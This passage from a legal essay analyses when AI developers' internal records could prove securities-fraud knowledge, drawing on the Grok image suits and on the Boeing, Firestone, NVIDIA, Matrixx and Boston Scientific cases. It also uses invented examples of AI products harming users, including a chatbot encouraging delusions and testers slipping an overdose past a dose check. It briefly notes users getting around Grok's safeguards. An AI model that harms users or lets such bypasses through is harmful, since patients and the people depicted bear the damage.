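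Oregon's allegations about knowledge include figures reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). xAI and X, the social network that hosts Grok, sent a national clearinghouse 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that users made and posted about three million sexualised images with Grok in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. SpaceX says that the people responsible deliberately broke its rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it promptly tightened them.

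In a section 10(b) case, the judge would ask what those numbers suggest an executive believed when he gave a particular assurance. The judge would also weigh innocent explanations, such as that reports rose because the company had become better at detecting abuse. Oregon's complaint does not have to win that comparison. The state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act allows penalties for wilful violations, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that it was breaking the law.

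The allegations in the states' complaints would not be enough for SpaceX's shareholders, because the surge in images came before SpaceX bought xAI in February and listed in June. Someone who bought shares in July would need to identify a statement that misled her when she bought, such as an assurance after the surge that the safeguards now worked.

The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November in San Francisco Superior Court. They want to block the companies from developing their AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and generally does not require proof of what the defendant knew. They still allege that the defendants "know there is no reliable method to control their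 AI systems".

Much of their evidence for this comes from public statements by the companies and their executives. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly", and they cite Anthropic's warning about insurance. The same statements would be awkward for an investor alleging fraud, because they suggest that the executives knew of the general danger but also that they did not hide it. The investor would need evidence that the executives knew something more specific and left it out.

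The nuisance suit against SpaceX and xAI concerns noise, not the behaviour of AI models. According to The News International's *Musk's xAI, SpaceX face legal action over data center 'nuisance'* (2026), Mississippi residents accuse the companies of negligence and say that a power plant serving the companies' data centres makes "omnipresent and inescapable" noise. The residents sued in federal court, but the strong-inference rule does not apply to this suit either, because it depends on the type of claim, not the court.

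### Injury claims and punitive damages

More than a dozen people have sued SpaceX over sexual images of them that they say Grok generated, Claims Journal reports. Like the child's family in the Dosewell case, people who sue a developer over an injury may have to prove only carelessness, or no state of mind at all. In a failure-to-warn suit, they may have to show the developer knew or should have known of the danger. In federal court, they plead these claims under Rule 8. Bills in Congress could change the law on AI injuries, but state law governs most of these claims for now.

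The developer's knowledge matters more if the plaintiff asks for punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. In California she must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved or have approved the conduct.

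To win punitive damages in California, the Dosewell family might have to show that a senior executive knew the software missed one dangerous order in forty and consciously sold it without a warning. The jury would have to find this highly probable, whereas investors can proceed under *Tellabs* if the culpable and innocent explanations are equally compelling. But the family would not have to meet the higher standard until trial, after seeing the company's files.

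### The securities suits so far

Shah and colleagues counted 51 securities class actions with AI-related allegations from 2020 to 2025, including some under section 11. Investors filed a record 16 of them in 2025, about 8 percent of all securities class actions that year. In 33 of the 51, investors accused the company of "AI washing" (exaggerating what its AI could do or how much the business depended on it). In 18, they said the company had failed to disclose risks or limitations, and in six, they said an algorithm had failed. Some suits fall into more than one group.

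The suit against Apple is a typical AI-washing case. Investors say Apple advertised a more personal version of Siri when it had no working model of one, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* (2026). Apple's motion to dismiss was pending in May 2026.

Investors have had mixed results at that stage. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) reviewed the nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI-related suits filed between January 2023 and June 2025. Judges granted all nine motions at least in part, and the suits were no more likely to survive than other securities cases. The Bloomberg Government article, written by investors' lawyers, says without giving figures that judges dismiss AI suits less often than others. Nine rulings are too few to settle the matter, and counting partial dismissals makes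 investors' record look worse than it is, because a company that defeats only some of the claims still faces discovery on the rest.

Many complaints fail before scienter becomes decisive because investors cannot show that the statement was false. In a suit against the software company GitLab, three former employees described gaps in its AI platform's performance but did not identify a single feature that fell short, Pao and colleagues write. By contrast, the judge in a suit against the logistics company GigaCloud found that investors had adequately pleaded that its claim to use "complex AI software" was false. Employees said that the company relied on manual calculations and 100 IT staff instead.

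In the suit against Vicor, which makes components for AI hardware, the judge found that investors had not adequately pleaded scienter and also treated the company's statements about an expected customer agreement as protected forecasts. In April 2026 a New Jersey judge dismissed a suit against the data company Innodata but allowed the investor to try again. Mealey's *Judge: Investor Didn't Suitably Plead Falsity, Scienter Against AI Company* (2026), which appears to describe the same ruling, lists falsity, scienter and the link to the investor's loss as the failings.

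No investor appears to have sued a frontier developer for hiding a safety defect. The closest securities cases concern self-driving cars and a weapons scanner. One likely reason is that Anthropic and SpaceX listed only in 2026, and shareholders usually sue after bad news lowers the share price. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so a suit against it would probably begin in the Northern District of California, where investors filed 14 of the 51 AI-related cases. The judge would follow the Ninth Circuit's Washington Mutual ruling, which gives some weight to vague allegations.

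## When do internal documents show that a company knew?

Investors have sued over a social network, an airliner, a car tyre and a graphics chip, relying each time on internal records that seemed to contradict the company's public statements. The courts considered what those records showed about an executive's knowledge.

### Who read the document, and when

In early 2018, investigators at Google found a flaw in Google+, its social network. For three years, outside developers had been able to collect profile details that users had marked as private, such as email addresses and birth dates. Google kept only two weeks of access records, so it could not tell which developers had taken which data. It estimated that the flaw had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people. Its legal and policy staff described the flaw and other security weaknesses in a memo for senior executives. Congress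 was then questioning Facebook about a similar leak, and the staff warned that disclosing the problems would almost guarantee that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify too.

The investors alleged that Pichai read the memo in early April and approved a plan to keep the flaw secret. On 23 April, Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed a quarterly report that referred investors to the risks in its last annual report, including the damage that a leak of user data could do. Alphabet said there had been "no material changes" to those risks, and repeated this in July. The Wall Street Journal revealed the memo in October.

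Alphabet argued that Google had fixed the flaw before the first report and that no user had been harmed. Judge Sandra Ikuta, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), rejected these arguments. She wrote that Google's business depended on trust, and that the fix did not undo three years of exposure or remove the other weaknesses staff had described. She also found it implausible that the company had merely been careless in leaving the flaw out of its reports, because the executives had allegedly considered disclosing it and decided against it. The investors did not allege that Larry Page, Alphabet's chief executive, had read the memo, but Ikuta inferred that Pichai had told him and attributed Page's knowledge to the company. The claims over both quarterly reports went forward.

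Investors who sued Boeing also had damaging documents, but its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, received them too late to support some of the investors' claims. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed after an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. In the first few weeks after the crash, Muilenburg told interviewers that pilots already had a procedure for dealing with such a failure.

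In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022), a federal judge in Chicago ruled that the investors had adequately alleged these assurances were misleading, because they had explained in detail why a pilot who followed the procedure would usually have been unable to pull the plane out of its dive. The judge still dismissed the claims because the investors had not alleged particular facts suggesting that Muilenburg knew this when he spoke.

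The investors' best evidence of Muilenburg's knowledge was messages from Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. In 2016, Forkner had told a colleague that MCAS was behaving wildly in a flight simulator and that he had unknowingly misled regulators about it. The investors alleged that Muilenburg received these messages in February 2019. A second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed the next month, and Muilenburg reassured the public again. The judge allowed claims over several of these later statements because Muilenburg allegedly knew by then what Forkner had written.

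Forkner's lawyer said his client had been complaining about a faulty simulator, not the aircraft. That is a believable account of what Forkner meant two years before the first crash. It is a weaker defence for Muilenburg, who allegedly received the messages after the Lion Air crash, when he had much more reason to ask whether the aircraft had the same problem.

For the earlier assurances, the investors pointed to a safety board Boeing convened after the Lion Air crash. A Boeing engineer later testified to Congress that the board had concluded the pilots did not respond quite as the designers had assumed. The investors did not allege that Muilenburg knew of this conclusion. The judge wrote that even if he had known, he might have believed that pilots needed little more than a reminder of the procedure. That belief might have been unreasonable, but it suggested carelessness at worst.

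Judge Franklin Valderrama relied in part on Forkner's messages when he refused to dismiss the case in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Investors Gain Class Status in 737 MAX Safety Suit*, and he has since allowed the investors to sue as a class. In *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company* (2026), a separate suit in the same court, a group of equity funds challenged 341 statements. As Chiem (2026) reports in *Boeing Must Face Trimmed 737 Max Securities Fraud Suit*, the judge let the funds pursue claims over some statements made after the two crashes but dismissed claims tied to a door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in 2024.

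### What the document contradicts

The tyre case shows how much depends on the wording of the public statement. During the 1990s, Firestone, an American subsidiary of the Japanese tyre maker Bridgestone, supplied tyres for the Ford Explorer. Some of the tyres lost their treads at speed, and the vehicles rolled over. The investors alleged that these accidents had killed about 174 people in the United States by 2000.

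Judge Louis Oberdorfer described Firestone's own records in *City of Monroe Employees Retirement System v. Bridgestone Corporation* (2005). In 1996, the company tested tyres from its factory in Decatur, Illinois, for durability at high speed. In one sample, 18 of 129 tyres failed, and in another, 31 of 229 failed. Tread separations in one model rose by 194 percent between 1998 and 1999. Another model accounted for most of the claims against Firestone but less than a tenth of its production.

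On 1 August 2000, as lawsuits and calls for a recall mounted, Firestone announced that "the objective data clearly reinforces our belief" in the quality and safety of its tyres, but eight days later it recalled 6.5 million of them.

Firestone argued that the announcement was only general optimism in defence of its products. Oberdorfer answered that the company had made a claim about what its data showed, and that a jury could compare that claim with the data. He accepted that Firestone might later produce other data supporting the claim, but on the facts alleged, he found a strong inference that Firestone had been at least reckless.

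The claims records were probably better evidence than the durability tests. The tests were four years old, and Oberdorfer did not say how many sound tyres would fail them. The claims were recent and concerned tyres on the road. Firestone's former head of quality assurance testified that senior executives had met at least quarterly from 1997 to 1999 to discuss the claims.

Oberdorfer applied the Sixth Circuit's old rule that scienter must be the most plausible inference, which sounds harder to satisfy than the *Tellabs* standard. But he mostly went through a list of nine signs of fraud, such as a gap between internal reports and public statements, and gave little attention to innocent explanations. A judge today would have to examine those explanations more closely. The investors would still have a good argument about the announcement, because a company that cites its data has presumably looked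 at it. No jury decided the matter, because the parties settled in September 2007, after discovery, according to Jones Day (2009), a law firm that represented the defence.

Firestone had the same records when it expressed "full confidence" in its tyres, but Oberdorfer rejected the claim over that phrase, calling such praise "too squishy" to matter to an investor. The claim over Muilenburg's assurance that the 737 MAX was safe also failed. So did the claim over Pichai's description of Google's privacy programme as "very robust and strong", although he had allegedly read the memo only weeks before.

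A claim can depend on the exact wording of one statement. On Alphabet's earnings calls in April and July, its head of investor relations referred listeners to the same risk warnings as the quarterly reports did. Ikuta dismissed the claims over the calls because the head of investor relations had not said that the risks were unchanged. Developers of AI systems often say that they take safety seriously. Under these rulings, an investor would have little basis for a claim over that statement, even with a memo proving that the chief executive thought otherwise. The investor would have a stronger claim if the developer had said, "We have found no way to bypass our safeguards."

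Warnings about risk can also be specific enough to support a claim. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit followed *Alphabet* and allowed claims over Facebook's warnings that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. The investors had adequately alleged that these warnings were false because they presented misuse as a mere possibility when it had already happened.

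An investor also has to connect a document to a particular statement. Edward Pierson, a manager at the factory that built both crashed planes, had directly warned Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, about poor production there. But the investors had not explained which of Boeing's statements his warnings made false or misleading, so the judge gave the warnings no weight.

### What executives did in response

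An executive who receives a memo may not read it, understand it or believe it, but her later actions can help a judge decide whether she did. Pichai and Page allegedly approved a plan to shut down the consumer version of Google+ because of the problems described in the memo. People rarely close a product with 395 million monthly users over a report they haven't read or don't believe. The alleged decision to conceal the flaw also suggested that the executives knew how the public would react to it.

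Firestone's conduct was more ambiguous. According to the complaint, it reimbursed the insurer State Farm for accidents without telling the public and quietly replaced tyres in Arizona. It also agreed to add a nylon layer to its tyres in Venezuela if the government there kept the change secret. Oberdorfer treated the secret settlements as a sign that the company knew of the problem, or at least had reason to investigate it. The Venezuelan agreement seems the best support for that view, because Firestone changed the product and, according to a government document, feared that disclosure would endanger the brand. The payments to State Farm are weaker evidence, since companies often settle claims privately to save legal costs.

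A company's response can also favour the defendant. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin that referred them to the existing procedure. An executive who believed the procedure worked would have done the same, so the bulletin fitted the innocent explanation that the judge accepted.

### Records the investors have not seen

The investors in these three cases could describe particular records because reporters, congressional committees or earlier lawsuits had revealed them. Investors in NVIDIA, which makes graphics chips, had to work out what the company's records probably contained.

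In 2017 and 2018, cryptocurrency miners were buying chips that NVIDIA had designed for video games. Their demand was likely to vanish if cryptocurrency prices fell. The investors alleged that the chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the market that miners accounted for only a small part of the company's business, when he knew they were buying far more. The investors did not have the internal sales data, but former employees said that NVIDIA tracked purchases by miners and that Huang followed sales closely and could see the data.

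The investors also hired an economics consultancy, which estimated NVIDIA's sales to miners from public data on the computing power used for mining and from the company's market share. It concluded that NVIDIA had understated its revenue from miners by more than $1 billion over fifteen months. Analysts at an investment bank had separately reached a similar figure.

NVIDIA's innocent explanation was that its records might have been consistent with what Huang said. It sold most of its chips to other companies, which put them into graphics cards, so it could not be sure who used them. In *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let the claims against Huang and the company proceed. The majority thought it unlikely that an executive who watched sales so closely had missed demand on that scale. Judge Gabriel Sanchez objected in dissent that the consultancy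 had used none of NVIDIA's internal data. He thought the investors were using an outside estimate in place of reports whose contents they could not describe.

NVIDIA appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed to decide whether investors who rely on internal documents must state with particularity what those documents contained, and whether an expert's opinion can take the place of particular facts in showing that a statement was false. The Court heard argument in November 2024. Four weeks later, without answering either question, it dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", which means that it should not have taken the case. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore still binds federal trial judges in California and the other western states, but judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

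That matters for AI because outsiders can often test a product themselves. Suppose independent researchers give Dosewell 4,000 dangerous drug orders and it misses 100 of them. Investors could argue that the developer's own tests must have shown a similar rate, and that the statement "Our tests show that Dosewell catches every dangerous dose" was false. They would still need evidence about what the chief executive saw, which in the NVIDIA case came from former employees. The reconstruction would also be less reliable than it was for NVIDIA, because a company's revenue from miners in a given quarter is one number, while an AI system's failure rate depends on the test, and the developer may honestly have used an easier one.

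### The records of an AI developer

Together, the rulings favour investors who can show that a specific report reached a named executive before she spoke, that her statement contradicted it, and that she acted on it. AI developers keep several kinds of record that could meet some of these conditions. Evaluation results are scores from structured tests. A red-team report is written by people who deliberately tried to make the system fail, and it describes how they did it. Launch-review minutes record the meeting at which managers decide whether to release a product. A risk register is a running list of possible hazards, usually with a rating and a person responsible for each. The table gives an invented example of each record for Dosewell.

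| Record | What it contains | Statement it would contradict | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Dosewell missed 100 of 4,000 dangerous orders | "Our tests show that Dosewell catches every dangerous dose" | The chief executive saw only a summary that omitted the misses |
| Red-team report | Testers got an overdose past the software by entering the dose in micrograms | "Our testers found no way past the dose check" | She was told about a later round of testing, which found nothing |
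| Launch-review minutes | She approved the release after hearing that it had failed the company's safety limit | "Dosewell met all our safety limits before release" | She understood that engineers had fixed the failure before the release date |
| Risk register | "Missed overdose: severe, possible" | "We have identified no serious risks to patients" | She never read the register |

Launch-review minutes are likely to be the most useful to investors because they usually record the date, who was present and what was decided. In the example, the chief executive could not plausibly deny being told about the failed limit. She might still claim that she expected a repair, so the investors would want the next set of minutes to see whether anyone had reported one.

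Evaluation results are more specific, but executives often don't see them. A developer may run thousands of tests on a system before release, and its chief executive will see few of the scores. In 1999, the investor in *Silicon Graphics* lost partly because she could not identify who had received the internal reports about faulty chips. An investor who has Dosewell's complete test results but cannot show who received them would have the same problem.

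Dates are also harder to use as evidence with software than with tyres. A tyre that failed a test in 1996 had the same design as others already on the road. A developer may retrain an AI system several times between a test in March and a public statement in May, and the chief executive may honestly believe that the new version no longer has the fault. Investors would need to show that the fault was still there in the version she described and that she had reason to know it. A second test in late April with the same result would strongly support their case.

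Investors would still need the hospital's letter to contradict the chief executive's original claim that no missed warning had ever harmed a patient, because none of the four records would do so.

### Warnings that staff write as a matter of routine

A developer could object that its safety team's job is to imagine what might go wrong. If the team writes a warning before every release, another warning does not show that anyone at the company believed it. Treating each warning as proof of knowledge would also put a developer with a careful safety team in a worse position than a developer that never looked for problems.

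Suppose Dosewell's safety team has reviewed 100 releases and warned of possible harm to patients each time, and five of those releases turned out to have a serious defect. When the chief executive reads the same warning about the next release, she learns almost nothing, because the chance of a serious defect is still about 5 percent.

But suppose the team also recommended delaying eight of the 100 releases, including four of the five with a serious defect. When the team recommends a delay, the chance of a serious defect is therefore about one in two. A chief executive who knew that record, received such a recommendation and then assured investors that the release was free of serious defects would have trouble calling the recommendation routine. Investors who want to rely on a warning should therefore find out how often the team gives one.

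The objection is also much weaker when staff report something that has already happened. Google's lawyers and policy staff are paid to worry too, and they were worrying when they predicted congressional hearings. But the flaw already existed, as did the claims that Firestone's executives discussed each quarter, and people could know about either without sharing an employee's fears.

Even a routine warning can matter if the company publicly denies that it exists. "We believe Dosewell is safe" may be honest even if a safety researcher disagrees, because executives are entitled to weigh her view against others. But "No one on our safety team has raised a concern about this release" is false if she has raised one, even if the chief executive thought she was wrong. A chief executive who had read her warning would have known that the statement was false.

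Colleagues' replies to a warning may matter as much as the warning itself. Suppose a safety researcher writes on 2 May that overdoses entered in micrograms can get past Dosewell. Two days later, the chief engineer replies that his team has corrected the fault and that the new version caught all 500 such orders in a fresh test. If the chief executive read both messages before telling investors on 10 May that Dosewell had no known faults, the innocent explanation is much stronger. Investors could not hide the reply by quoting only the warning, because the judge may consider the rest of a document on which the complaint relies. If the engineer had instead replied that the company had to meet the launch date, without addressing the fault, the exchange would help the investors.

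## How many incident reports amount to knowledge?

Many warnings about a product come from outside the company, in complaints from customers or letters from doctors. A single complaint rarely proves anything, because people fall ill for many reasons and some will have used the product shortly before. In a 2011 case against the company Matrixx, the Supreme Court considered when such reports can support a securities fraud claim.

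Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy sprayed or dabbed inside the nose. According to Brecher's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2012), the company sold millions of Zicam products from 1999 to 2003 and received between 12 and 23 reports of users losing their sense of smell. It did not tell investors about the reports when it raised its sales forecasts in October 2003. When journalists linked Zicam to loss of smell a few months later, Matrixx called the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading". Its share price fell from $13.05 to $9.94 after the television programme *Good Morning America* covered the story.

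The trial judge dismissed the investors' suit because they had not alleged a statistically significant number of reports. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than one time in 20. Matrixx asked the Supreme Court to make statistical significance a requirement, and the Court unanimously refused. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so a reasonable investor might too. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* points out that the Court had to decide only whether investors would have cared about the reports, not whether Zicam causes loss of smell.

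Sotomayor did not think that every report matters to investors. Her opinion noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recorded nearly 500,000 reports of harm after drug use in 2009 alone, and Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II* repeats the figure. The existence of reports does not by itself show that a drug caused the harm. Investors need "something more", which can come from the reports' source, content and context.

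Matrixx's investors had all of these. Three of the people who contacted the company were specialists or researchers, including the neurological director of a foundation that studies smell and taste. One of them, Bruce Jafek, described ten patients who had felt an immediate, severe burning and then lost their sense of smell. Two of the three also told the company about earlier studies linking zinc in the nose to loss of smell. Zicam brought in about 70 percent of Matrixx's sales, so anything that threatened the product also threatened the company.

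Those facts explained why the reports mattered to investors, but scienter was a separate question. Matrixx argued for a statistical rule there too, but Sotomayor rejected it and looked at how the company had behaved. Matrixx had hired a consultant to review the product and had refused to let Jafek name Zicam in a conference presentation. It had also issued a press release suggesting that studies had ruled out loss of smell, though it had run no such studies. The Court found it at least as likely that executives understood what the reports would do to the share price as that they innocently thought the reports meaningless.

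A dozen reports were therefore enough, given what Matrixx did about them and what it told the public. Brecher objects that "something more" is too vague to guide companies, which may start disclosing trivial complaints to be safe. That worry seems overstated, because the Court repeated that securities law requires disclosure only when silence would make a company's statements misleading, so a company that avoids vouching for a product's safety has much less to correct.

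### A company that was still looking for the cause

A company may also argue that it had noticed the complaints but did not yet know what they meant. Boston Scientific argued this about Taxus, a stent (a tiny tube that holds a blocked artery open). A doctor inflates a small balloon to expand the stent, then deflates the balloon and pulls it out. In some patients the balloon failed to deflate.

The company had received 30 to 40 such reports from Europe before it launched Taxus in the United States in March 2004, and American doctors soon sent more. On 2 July the company recalled 200 stents. Two weeks later it recalled another 85,000, along with 11,000 of an older model, and disclosed that it knew of three deaths across the two products. Investors alleged that executives had blamed doctors' inexperience while knowing that the fault lay in manufacturing. They cited as evidence a manufacturing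 change that the company had begun planning in December 2003.

Boston Scientific replied that it would have made the change anyway, and that the European complaints had faded as doctors got used to the device. The trial judge dismissed the case as "fraud by hindsight", meaning a claim that executives must have known of a problem early because things later turned out badly.

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed him. In *Mississippi Public Employees' Retirement System v. Boston Scientific Corporation*, Judge Lynch (2008) accepted that some facts supported the company, but thought the investors' explanation "at least equally strong", which is enough under *Tellabs*. The company had told regulators that it changed the process "as a result of its investigation" into the balloons. Its chief operating officer had said on 29 July that the problem was fixed, a week before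 the company recalled another 3,000 stents.

The investors then got discovery, but the evidence undermined their case. Lynch (2011), in the later ruling of the same name, upheld judgment for the company because a reasonable jury could not find scienter on that evidence. The investors had confused two problems, one of which was that some balloons stuck to the stent's coating. Complaints about sticking declined as doctors gained experience, and executives had mostly been answering questions about sticking when they spoke of doctors' unfamiliarity.

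The counts also favoured the company. In May 2003 its investigators found 20 balloons that had failed to deflate among more than 260,000 devices of the older model from its Irish factory, and none among 31,000 Taxus devices. The company adjusted its manufacturing that month, and by November it had received only two complaints about the tens of thousands of devices the factory had made since.

The company later added a step called cone puffing, which secured the stent more firmly, to the devices it made for the American launch. In August 2004, an engineer noted in an email that complaints about devices from the Irish factory had risen from 15 per million to 240 per million after the change. A sixteenfold rise is hard to dismiss, but the email came after the recalls, and the investors had no evidence that executives had recognised the effect of cone puffing before the first recall. A March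 memo described a related step as "highly suspected" but added that the team could not yet connect it to the fault.

### What a count can show

The arithmetic behind such a comparison is simple. Take an invented chatbot, Larkspur, with 50 million users. Doctors and families sometimes report that a user has gone into hospital with psychosis soon after long conversations with it. Assume that two such reports per million users would arrive each year even if Larkspur were harmless, because some people who become psychotic will have been using a chatbot anyway. The developer should then expect

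50 million users × 2 reports per million = 100 reports a year

The actual number will vary by chance. If the events are rare and independent, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the expected number. If the expected number is 100, the standard deviation is 10.

| Reports in a year | Distance from the expected 100 | Chance of at least this many if Larkspur is harmless |
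|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 standard deviation | About 17 percent |
| 120 | 2 standard deviations | About 3 percent |
| 180 | 8 standard deviations | Less than one in a trillion |

A harmless product would produce 110 reports or more about one year in six, so 110 is no reason for alarm. Even 120 may mean little if the developer tracks a hundred kinds of harm, since about three of them would reach that number by chance, but chance cannot explain 180.

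Something other than Larkspur might still explain the reports. If the true background rate were 3.6 per million, the developer should have expected 180 reports. A newspaper story about chatbots and psychosis could also prompt families to report cases they otherwise wouldn't have. Individual medical histories may not resolve the doubt. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 percent of the cases researchers classed as "AI psychosis" at one large medical centre were patients having their first episode. Everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode at some point, and a growing share of them will have used a chatbot, so a first episode soon after heavy chatbot use is suspicious but could be a coincidence.

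Suppose the developer's chief executive tells investors in June, "We have seen no sign that Larkspur harms anyone's mental health." The support team has the 180 reports, the finance team knows how many users there are, and a safety researcher has worked out the background rate. If the chief executive has heard only that there were 180 reports, she may reasonably think that fewer than four complaints per million users is very good. She needs all three numbers to see that reports are 80 percent above the background rate. The odds against chance may be a trillion to one, but that isn't evidence that she has seen the comparison. A slide showing "180 reports, 100 expected", from a meeting she is recorded as attending, would be far better evidence of her knowledge than another hundred reports in the support team's inbox.

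### What would make the count more convincing

Investors would have a better case if the extra reports came from one version of the model. Suppose 40 million people use an older version of Larkspur and 10 million use a newer one. The developer should expect 80 reports about the old version and 20 about the new. If it receives 80 and 100, the whole excess comes from the new version. A newspaper story should have increased reports about both, so publicity would be a poor explanation for the excess, though the new version may have attracted people who were already more vulnerable. Boston Scientific looked for clusters of this kind and opened an inquiry in early 2003 partly because three of eleven complaints came from the same manufacturing batch.

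Engineers might also try to reproduce the failure by rerunning a conversation in which Larkspur told a user that his neighbours were reading his thoughts. A chatbot's answers vary, so one harmless answer would prove little, but if Larkspur encouraged the delusion in 30 of 100 attempts, the engineers would know that the behaviour was real. Not knowing whether it had made the user ill would not help an executive who had read the result and then said "Larkspur does not encourage delusions". Repeated failures to reproduce a complaint would favour the company. Boston Scientific could not replicate 12 of the 42 complaints about Taxus balloons that it had counted by the first recall.

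Triage notes record how serious staff think a report is and whom they told about it. They help show that someone read the report, since a developer can receive one without anyone opening it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing conversations it was supposed to review. A backlog like that supports the innocent explanation that staff had not read a particular conversation. But it would count against an executive who knew about the backlog and told investors that staff promptly reviewed every dangerous conversation.

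A postponed fix can be the most damaging evidence because it suggests, as the decision to close Google+ did, that executives believed the problem was real. But the reason for the delay matters. Boston Scientific's investors argued that the company had held back a better way of welding the balloon to protect its launch date. The engineers' records showed that they had not finished testing it, and one engineer testified that "an awful lot more work" remained. Lynch would not infer scienter from the company's failure to announce a repair that might have caused new problems. If Larkspur's engineers had a tested correction ready in April and an executive delayed it until after a June share sale, investors could make the argument that failed against Boston Scientific, because the fix was ready to use.

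### Missing reports and duplicates

Most people who suffer harm never report it. If doctors and families report one case in ten, Larkspur's 180 reports represent 1,800 cases, and the 80 extra reports represent 800 extra cases. Larkspur's reports can still be compared with the background rate as long as that rate also counts only reported cases, because underreporting then reduces both numbers by the same proportion.

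The comparison fails if the two numbers come from different sources. Hospital records might show that 20 people per million develop the condition each year, which would mean 1,000 cases among Larkspur's users. An executive who compared 180 complaints with those 1,000 expected cases would conclude that users developed the condition less often than other people. She would be wrong, and perhaps careless, but the mistake would help her defence by explaining why she believed her own assurance.

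Duplicates cause the opposite error. A patient's mother, his doctor and a journalist may all write to the company about the same episode. If the 180 reports concern only 90 people, and the expected number is 100 people, there is no excess. An executive who knows that her staff have not yet removed the duplicates has a decent reason to wait before drawing conclusions. That reason gets weaker every month, since removing duplicates is routine work.

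Investors may also accuse a company of hiding reports. The FDA found that, over eighteen months, Boston Scientific had failed to submit 66 reports of death or serious injury within 30 days. Lynch gave this little weight because the investors had not shown how many of the 66 involved balloons that failed to deflate, or how many fell in the months at issue. The FDA had also attributed some of the lapses to human error and had not suggested that any were deliberate.

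### A company that does not count

A developer that never counts its incident reports will have no damaging comparison in its files, so investors must argue that its ignorance was reckless. The First Circuit defines recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading investors. The defendant must either have actually known of that danger or have faced one so obvious that he must have known. Failing to set up a good monitoring system would usually be negligence, which is not enough.

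A deliberate refusal to count incident reports can suggest that an executive suspected a problem, depending on her reason for refusing. If Larkspur's head of safety proposed counting the psychosis reports and the chief executive replied that she did not want a number that lawyers could find, her reply would suggest that she expected the number to be bad. If she refused because she needed the same engineers to keep the service running, her refusal would suggest only that she had other priorities.

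Her public statements matter too. "We have no evidence that Larkspur causes psychosis" may be literally true of a company that has never looked, but investors will assume that it has. Matrixx got into trouble for a similar statement. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's (2011) summary of the ruling, the company said that the safety of Zicam's active ingredient was well established when it had evidence of a biological link to loss of smell and "had conducted no studies to disprove that link". Investors could argue that a developer that had run no checks gave the same false impression of having investigated.

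A developer that counts its reports can protect itself by publishing the numbers. Boston Scientific's reports to the FDA were public, and stock analysts regularly quoted them, which made it harder to argue that the company had concealed the problem.

### One published figure, read both ways

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 percent of the people using ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer applied those rates to the more than 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week and got 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

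An investor alleging fraud would stress that those groups were large and that OpenAI had measured them. She would also cite the test results OpenAI published with those figures. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading found that an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the new version. If an executive had seen the lower score and then told investors that ChatGPT handled such conversations reliably, that statement would be hard to defend.

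OpenAI could answer that the tests were deliberately hard, so the scores do not describe ordinary conversations. Its 0.07 percent estimate also counts people who seem unwell whether or not ChatGPT contributed. Mental illness also occurs among people who do not use chatbots, and the company gave no comparison with similar people in that group. The estimate is therefore like knowing that Larkspur received 180 reports without knowing that 100 were expected.

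The estimate may also include many people who are well. OpenAI warned that even a very accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test is right 99 percent of the time, among a million people it correctly flags 99 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flags 9,999 who don't. OpenAI also wrote in 2026 that its systems may miss some people in real danger, because signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. That limitation would help an executive accused of ignoring a particular conversation, but it would hurt one who had promised that the company could spot every user in crisis.

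Since October 2025, investors can hardly say that OpenAI hid these figures. To challenge an earlier statement, they would need to know when the company first produced the estimate, which executives saw it, and what those executives said. The estimate of 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people a week, would be strong evidence against an executive who had seen it and told investors that almost no one in a mental health crisis used ChatGPT, but it would not contradict a statement that the company had not found that ChatGPT causes psychosis.

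## Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

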